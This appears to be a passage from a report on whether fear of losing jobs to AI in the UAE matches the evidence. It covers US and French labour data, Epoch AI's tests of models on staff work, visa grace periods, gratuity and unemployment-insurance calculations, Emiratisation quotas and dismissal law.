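Job advertisements are quick to collect and good at showing which skills employers want. If more of them ask for experience with AI tools, demand for that experience has almost certainly risen. But they don't show whether the employer hired anyone, or whether a new hire filled an extra post or replaced someone. A firm with 100 employees that loses 10 a year will advertise about 10 jobs. If 20 start leaving each year, it will advertise about 20, and demand will seem to have doubled even though the firm hasn't grown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that AI can inflate the number of advertisements by making it easy for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

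UAE employers that have publicly blamed AI for staff cuts are hard to find. Multinational companies usually announce global totals without a UAE figure, and private firms can let contracts expire without announcing anything. The best local evidence is indirect or anecdotal. In Workday's survey, a third of UAE organisations used AI to take on more work without adding staff, which is how slower hiring would begin. Sreejith NK, the Dubai writer who turned freelance, lost a secure job because of AI, but one case can't show how common that is. In The National's small LinkedIn poll, 7% of respondents, or about 14 people, said AI had already replaced them.

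Even if an employer publicly attributed job cuts to AI, the claim would need checking. DG Trésor notes that the first redundancies attributed to AI have been mainly in finance and information technology, but that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for cuts they would have made anyway. Attributing cuts to AI sounds better to investors than admitting that the company hired too many people.

### War and the business cycle

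The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, makes UAE figures for that year especially hard to interpret. A war across the Gulf can be expected to hurt airlines, hotels, shipping and property regardless of whether they use AI. The war is unlikely to explain the results from the United States and France, because the American gap had already reached 15% by July 2025 and the French data end about a month after the war began.

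The war could hide an effect of AI on jobs in the UAE as easily as it could cause job losses that look like one. If hotels cut 8% of their waiters and 12% of their reservation clerks in the same year that banks cut 1% of their clerks, comparing bank clerks with waiters would suggest that jobs exposed to AI were safer. Comparing reservation clerks with waiters, who work in hotels facing the same loss of guests, would show a gap of 4 percentage points that the fall in tourism doesn't obviously explain. AI might explain it, but so might hotels' need for waiters, but not reservation clerks, to serve local diners.

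Interest rates matter in the UAE too, because the dirham is pegged to the US dollar and local rates largely follow American ones. When US rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, companies that had borrowed heavily would have had a reason to slow hiring. To separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, any UAE study would need to start several years before 2022 and compare jobs within the same industry.

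The war may also have affected the fear that Oliver Wyman measured. One of its survey rounds took place in April 2026, when an employee of a Dubai travel agency, for example, had reason to fear losing their job because of the war as well as AI. Most of the answers date from 2025, so the war can't account for much of the 67%.

### How much of a job AI can do

Employment records reflect decisions employers made months ago, often about older AI systems. Testing the newest models on real work gives an idea of what employers could do next.

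Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether AI could do its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary AI tests overstate what models can do at work. Such tests often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, favour tasks that are easy to mark, and sometimes resemble what the models were trained on. Hong and colleagues therefore chose tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and marked the models' output by the standard they expect of a colleague.

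The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch.

The second round, in November, tested six models, including newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two have almost the same score on Epoch's general index of AI ability. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so having one model check another's output wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

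An employer can need fewer people even if AI can't do anyone's whole job. Suppose a research article takes ten hours to write, and an AI draft takes four hours to check and repair. One researcher can then produce as much as two and a half did before. Whether the others keep their jobs depends on how many more articles people want, as with the insurance claims. If the draft misses the main point and takes nine hours to check and repair, AI saves only one hour per article and hardly changes the job.

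In the test, two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. That may matter more for employment than the failure to match staff, because companies often give contractors well-defined tasks and can stop using them without dismissing an employee.

Epoch's researchers still have jobs, even though their work is done almost entirely on computers, which makes it easier for AI than most work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 close to human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with uneven gaps, but points out that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer. A nurse in Sharjah or a site engineer in Abu Dhabi is much further from being replaced than an Epoch researcher.

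### Whether the fear is ahead of the evidence

If fearing for one's job means expecting to be dismissed soon because of AI, the 67% looks far too high. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, separations had not risen in American jobs exposed to AI, and experienced workers in those jobs were doing about as well as everyone else. French firms that used AI intensively had not shrunk noticeably. Workers with little experience have had the worst results so far, but they are a small part of any workforce. In ADP's sample, fewer than 10% of workers were aged 22 to 25.

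But workers' fears are about the future, and past employment data can't show what better AI will do. ADP's data end in June 2026 and the French data in March, months before the models that Epoch tested in November existed. The best score in Epoch's tests rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Companies also take time to reorganise around a new tool. DG Trésor says existing studies can't determine AI's total effect because they cover a short period and firms' adoption is still modest.

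Employers' forecasts suggest that AI will have some effect on jobs. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, describe a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Such forecasts are often wrong, but managers have no obvious reason to exaggerate future job cuts, and the effect they expect is much smaller than the collapse some workers may fear.

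The American gap has also kept widening, from 15% to 19% in less than a year. If it keeps growing, it may reach older workers. There is a hint of this in occupations with few graduates, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found exposed workers falling behind up to the age of 30.

Workers may, however, be afraid of struggling to find a new job rather than of being dismissed. In both France and Canada, people in exposed occupations were about as likely as before, or more likely, to keep their jobs, but those looking for a new one faced fewer openings. If an experienced bookkeeper in Dubai lost her job because her employer closed, whether because of the war or for another reason, she would be looking for work in one of the occupations where employers abroad have cut back most. AI would not have caused her to lose her job, but it could make it much harder to find another before her residence permit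 runs out.

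## What losing a job means in the UAE, and what protection exists

Most foreign workers who lose a job in the UAE have one to three months after their residence visa is cancelled to find another employer or leave the country. The law does almost nothing to prevent dismissal, but these workers do get notice, a payment based on length of service and, in most cases, up to three months of unemployment insurance.

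### Notice and final pay

In the private sector, MoHRE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (33) of 2021 Regarding the Regulation of Employment Relationships* lets either side end a contract for "any legitimate reason" with 30 to 90 days' written notice, depending on the contract. The worker receives full pay during the notice period and, if the employer ended the contract, may take one unpaid day off a week to look for work. During probation, which can last up to six months, the employer has to give only 14 days' notice. Contracts run for a fixed term, so an employer can also choose not to renew one.

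When the job ends, a foreign full-time employee with at least a year's service receives a gratuity. It is 21 days' basic pay for each of the first five years and 30 days' for each year after that, up to a total of two years' pay. Basic pay excludes allowances such as housing and transport, which are often a large part of a UAE salary. The employer has 14 days from the end of the contract to pay everything it owes.

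Under the law, dismissal is unlawful only if the employer fires someone for making a serious complaint to MoHRE or for bringing a lawsuit that proves valid. Even then, a court can award no more than three months' wages on top of notice pay and gratuity. Workers have stronger rights over unpaid money. MoHRE can itself rule on claims of up to 50,000 dirhams (about $13,600). If an employer withholds wages during a dispute, MoHRE can order it to keep paying them for up to two months.

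Other laws cover domestic workers, government staff, and employees in the financial free zones of Dubai and Abu Dhabi. In December 2026 the Abu Dhabi zone proposed stronger protection for employees, including compensation of up to two years' salary (Al-Minshawi, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Global Market proposes stronger employee protections*). It has not yet adopted the change.

### How long a foreign worker can stay

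A dismissed worker doesn't immediately lose the right to live in the UAE. According to the UAE Government's *General provisions for the residence visa*, the employer first applies to MoHRE to cancel the labour contract, and the worker also signs the application. To cancel the work permit, the employer must submit a letter from the worker confirming that she has received her wages and end-of-service benefits. The employer then applies to the federal immigration authority (ICP) to cancel her visa.

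The worker then has a grace period in which she can get a new permit with another employer. The UAE Government's *Terminating employment contracts and arbitrary dismissal* confirms that a dismissed employee may do so. If she stays beyond the grace period, she owes 50 dirhams a day.

The official visa page says only that the period can reach six months, depending on the type of resident. An undated note by a law firm, Erickson Immigration Group's *UAE*, gives the full list:

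| Grace period | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| 180 days | holders of Golden and Green visas and their families; widows and divorcees; students who have finished their studies; workers at MoHRE's skill levels 1 and 2 |
| 90 days | workers at skill level 3; property owners |
| 60 days | ordinary residents |
| 30 days | other categories |

The groups given a 180-day grace period match those ICP has named, according to Husain in *How to check your UAE visa grace period online*. The visa cancellation form shows the date by which the person must leave the UAE or change status.

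Skill levels 1 and 2 are managers and professionals, level 3 is technicians and level 4 is clerks. An engineer should get six months, while a data-entry clerk probably gets two. Dawoud and Habashy found clerical work the easiest to automate, so the office workers most exposed to AI have among the shortest times to find another job. A bookkeeper could get 60 or 90 days, depending on whether her permit lists her as a clerk or a technician.

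A family's position can be worse than the worker's. The residence visa of a spouse or child can't outlast their sponsor's, and sponsors must cancel their dependants' visas before their own. Khaleej Times' *UAE 6-month grace period after visa cancellation, expiry applies to some categories*, an older report, quotes an ICP call-centre agent as saying that skilled workers' dependants get a grace period of only 60 days, even when the worker gets 180. If that still holds, an engineer could have four months left to look for work when his children's permission to stay runs out.

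Foreigners with Golden or Green visas don't face this deadline. Golden visas last up to ten years and Green visas up to five, and neither requires an employer as sponsor, so holders who lose their jobs can stay in the country. The 180 days in the table apply only if the visa itself ends.

During the war with Iran, ICP also waived overstay fines for people who could not leave because of closed airspace and suspended flights, according to EY's *UAE cancels waiver of overstay fines and introduces 30-day grace period*. It ended the waiver in June 2026 and gave people until 9 July to leave or regularise their status.

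### Unemployment insurance

Since January 2023 the UAE has required most employees to insure themselves against losing their jobs. The UAE Government's *Unemployment Insurance scheme* says the obligation covers citizens and foreigners in the private sector and the federal government. It excludes domestic workers, people on temporary contracts, people under 18, owners who work in their own business, and Emiratis who qualify for retirement or already draw a pension. DLA Piper's *UAE unemployment insurance scheme now in effect* (2023) adds that the scheme has included free zones since May 2023. Workers who don't join face a fine of 400 dirhams.

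Al Bayan's *620 مليون درهم تعويضات التأمين ضد التعطل عن العمل منذ 2024* (2026) sets out the current rules for unemployment insurance. Workers with a basic salary of up to 16,000 dirhams a month pay 5 dirhams a month, and those who earn more pay 10. If they lose their job, they can receive 60% of their average basic salary over the previous 12 months, for up to three months per claim. To qualify, they must have subscribed for at least 12 months in a row, must not have resigned or been dismissed for disciplinary reasons, and must claim within 30 days.

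The maximum is 10,000 dirhams for the lower group and 20,000 for the higher one. Gulf News' *When ILOE compensation stops in the UAE and what affects your eligibility* says these are monthly limits. The lower limit never applies, because 60% of 16,000 is 9,600. The higher limit affects people with a basic salary above about 33,300 dirhams.

Suppose the bookkeeper has worked for her employer for four years. Her basic salary rose from 6,000 to 8,000 dirhams a month six months ago, and she also gets 5,000 a month in allowances. Her last monthly wage was therefore 13,000 dirhams (about $3,500), but her basic salary averaged 7,000 a month over the past year.

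| Payment | Calculation | Dirhams |
|---|---|---|
| Gratuity | 8,000 ÷ 30 × 21 days × 4 years | 22,400 |
| Unemployment insurance | 60% × 7,000 × 3 months | 12,600 |
| Total | | 35,000 |

The insurance pays her 4,200 dirhams a month, less than a third of her old salary. With the gratuity, she has a little under three months' wages to live on, plus any savings. Older guides would have led her to expect more. The scheme's own flyer, ILOE's *Involuntary Loss of Employment*, bases the payment on the last six months' salary, which would give her 4,800 dirhams a month.

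She may not receive all of it. Gulf News notes that payments stop when a claimant finds a job or leaves the country. If her grace period is 60 days and she has to leave at the end of it, she could lose the third payment and end up with 8,400 dirhams. Without a new job or another visa, many insured workers can't stay in the country for as long as the payments last.

Al Bayan reports, citing MoHRE's results up to the autumn of 2026, that the scheme covers 93% of the private-sector workers it is meant for and has paid out more than 620 million dirhams since 2024. More than 250 million of that went to about 28,000 people in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly 8,900 dirhams each. Their average basic salary was just under 5,000 dirhams if they all drew the full three months, and higher if many found work sooner.

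At that rate, about 37,000 people a year receive a payment. The National (2025) put the number of subscribers at nine million, so about one subscriber in 240 is paid each year. Far more people than that lose their jobs, because the count leaves out those who have subscribed for less than a year, those who leave the country without claiming, and those who agree to resign. Still, the share is far below Oliver Wyman's 67%.

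The scheme paid out 28 million dirhams a month in 2026, up from at most about 15 million a month in 2024 and 2025, or 370 million over the two years. The war is an obvious explanation, and more workers have now subscribed long enough to qualify. MoHRE's totals don't show how many claimants lost their jobs because of AI.

### Emirati citizens

A dismissed Emirati has the same right to notice as foreign colleagues but can't lose the right to live in the country. Under the labour law, citizens receive a pension through separate legislation instead of the gratuity, and rules meant to bring more citizens into the labour market do not count as discrimination.

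The most important of those rules is the Emiratisation quota. Since 2022, private firms with at least 50 employees have had to raise the Emirati share of their skilled jobs by 2 percentage points a year, with a goal of 10% by the end of 2026. Firms that fall short pay for each missing Emirati employee. Some employers have tried to meet the quota with fictitious employees, and the labour law now sets a fine of 100,000 to 1 million dirhams for each one.

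Because the quota is a share of staff, employers have a reason to keep Emiratis when they cut jobs. A firm with 100 skilled employees, eight of them Emirati, is two Emiratis short of the 10% target. If it brings in AI and dismisses 20 of the foreigners, its eight Emiratis make up 10% of the remaining 80, and it meets the target without hiring anyone. Dismissing an Emirati would move it further from the target. Whether firms actually reason this way is unknown.

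Most employed Emiratis hold government jobs, which the labour law doesn't cover. These jobs have their own employment rules and have traditionally been more secure, but the Dubai study found that government clerical staff were also exposed to AI.

### Whether the rules make the fear worse

An accountant in Leeds and an accountant in Dubai may both think there is a 5% chance of losing their job this year. If it happened, both would lose their income, but the one in Dubai might also have to move abroad and take her son out of school. The residence rules should therefore add more to people's worry about losing a job than to their estimate of the risk.

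Some of the survey results fit this idea. Fear of losing one's own job to AI was much more common in Oliver Wyman's UAE sample than in British polls. In *Confidence, trust and talent upskilling*, PwC notes that its UAE respondents were also focused on job security despite their confidence about AI.

Other results suggest the opposite. BCG's 2026 survey found less fear in the Gulf than in Britain, even though most Gulf office staff need an employer to stay in the country. In the 2023 poll by duke+mir and YouGov, Emiratis were more worried than Western expatriates, although only the expatriates could lose the right to live in the UAE. But Western expatriates tend to have well-paid jobs and a rich country to return to, so they don't represent Indian clerks or Filipino receptionists well.

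Unemployment insurance may also have eased some of the fear of losing a job. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *UAE unemployment insurance scheme* called it a "financial safety net, or comfort" for employees, who previously had none. That is an opinion about the scheme's design, and nobody seems to have measured whether the scheme makes workers feel calmer.

Comparing Gulf states would allow a rough test of whether protection reduces fear, because their unemployment schemes differ in how they treat foreigners. The National reports that Bahrain has insured both citizens and foreigners since 2006, with employers, employees and the state sharing contributions of 3% of wages. On the bookkeeper's wage, those contributions would total 390 dirhams a month, compared with the 5 she pays now. Saudi Arabia's scheme covers only citizens. If protection reduces fear, foreign clerks in Bahrain should be less afraid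 of AI than those in Saudi Arabia.

It would be even better to poll UAE workers in the same occupation and pay range about AI, and compare the answers of Golden visa holders with those of workers sponsored by their employers. Without such a study, the idea that residence rules add to the fear is plausible but unproven.

### Replacement by AI as a ground for dismissal

The labour law dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and its articles on dismissal do not mention AI. The legality of replacing someone with software depends on whether that is a "legitimate reason" for dismissal. The law doesn't define the term, as Legal 500's *Employment and Labour Law* (2026) points out.

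Needing fewer workers because of AI would very probably count as a valid reason for dismissal. Courts accepted cost-saving as a valid reason under the previous labour law, according to DMCC's *Legal corner employment law UAE redundancy dismissals*, and an employer that needs fewer clerks because of AI is saving costs in the same way. The current law has no separate procedure for redundancies, according to a legal guide on Mondaq, which advises employers to record a genuine business reason and give proper notice. Middle East Briefing's *Termination of Employment in the UAE (2026)* recommends choosing whom to dismiss by objective criteria. Both describe good practice, and an employer that ignored it would not automatically have broken the law.

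According to Mondaq's guide, workers can also challenge a dismissal that has nothing to do with their work or that hides discrimination. The article on unlawful dismissal is narrower and mentions only complaints and lawsuits. A clerk who suspected that "AI" was a pretext for replacing her with someone cheaper might have a case, but she would be relying on a court to read the law broadly.

Workers have a little more protection when AI changes a job without ending it. An employer needs an employee's written consent to move her permanently to fundamentally different work. If she is made to do such work without having consented, she can leave at once and keep her end-of-service rights. So a translator could refuse to become a full-time checker of machine output, though her employer could then give her notice.

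### Official AI programmes and training

The ministry that enforces these rules also uses AI heavily. Rasheed reports in *UAE labour market* that an AI system for checking work-permit documents has processed more than 11 million transactions, and that it cut the review time for each from about ten minutes to less than one. If a person would otherwise have spent ten minutes on every transaction, the system has saved at least 1.6 million hours, or around 900 years of full-time work. The ministry hasn't said what happened to the staff who used to check the documents.

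MoHRE has also built a model that simulates how policies might affect employment and wages. Rasheed describes what it can do but does not forecast how many jobs AI might eliminate or create.

For other programmes, announcements are easier to find than results. In 2024 Dubai launched One Million Prompters, a plan to teach a million people within three years to write good instructions for AI. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi's government set a goal of automating all its processes by 2027. Neither target shows how many people have completed a course, or whether the training helped anyone keep a job or find a new one.

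The best figures on training come from employers and cover the whole Gulf. The retail and property group Al-Futtaim surveyed 1,143 employees in six countries, mostly in consumer businesses (shops, hotels and car sales, for example). Al Bayan reports that 53% of organisations encouraged staff to use AI, but only 20% of workers had received intensive training. Among those aged 45 and over, 47% had received no formal training. Frontline staff and people in small organisations had benefited least.

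Intensively trained workers were 2.5 times as likely to feel confident with AI and twice as likely to save about four hours or more a week. Training may well help, but companies also tend to train people whose jobs suit AI, and keen employees volunteer for training. The survey doesn't show whether trained workers were less likely to lose their jobs.

### Workplace rules and the ministry's warning

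In November 2026 MoHRE warned employees not to enter their employers' confidential data or internal documents into public AI tools. The Arabic daily Emarat Al Youm reported the warning from the latest issue of the ministry's labour-market magazine. The magazine cited a global study in which one in three employees had entered sensitive work data into such tools without realising the risk. It otherwise encouraged workers to use AI, suggesting that they describe their job, experience and goals to a chatbot, then ask it to identify the skills they lack and write a weekly study plan.

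The warning is advice, so each employer can set its own rules. Ahmed Al Zarouni, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the article, thinks a complete ban would backfire because staff would turn to personal accounts and devices, where the company can't see what they share. He recommends giving staff approved tools instead. Many UAE workers admitted in KPMG's survey to breaking their employer's AI policies, which suggests they already behave much as he fears.

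Such use could lead to a worker's dismissal more directly than automation could. The labour law lets an employer dismiss a worker without notice, after a written investigation, if she reveals an industrial or intellectual-property secret and the employer suffers a loss. A court would have to decide whether pasting a secret into a chatbot counts as revealing it. If it did, she would lose her notice period and, because the dismissal was disciplinary, her unemployment insurance, both of which she would keep if a chatbot had replaced her.
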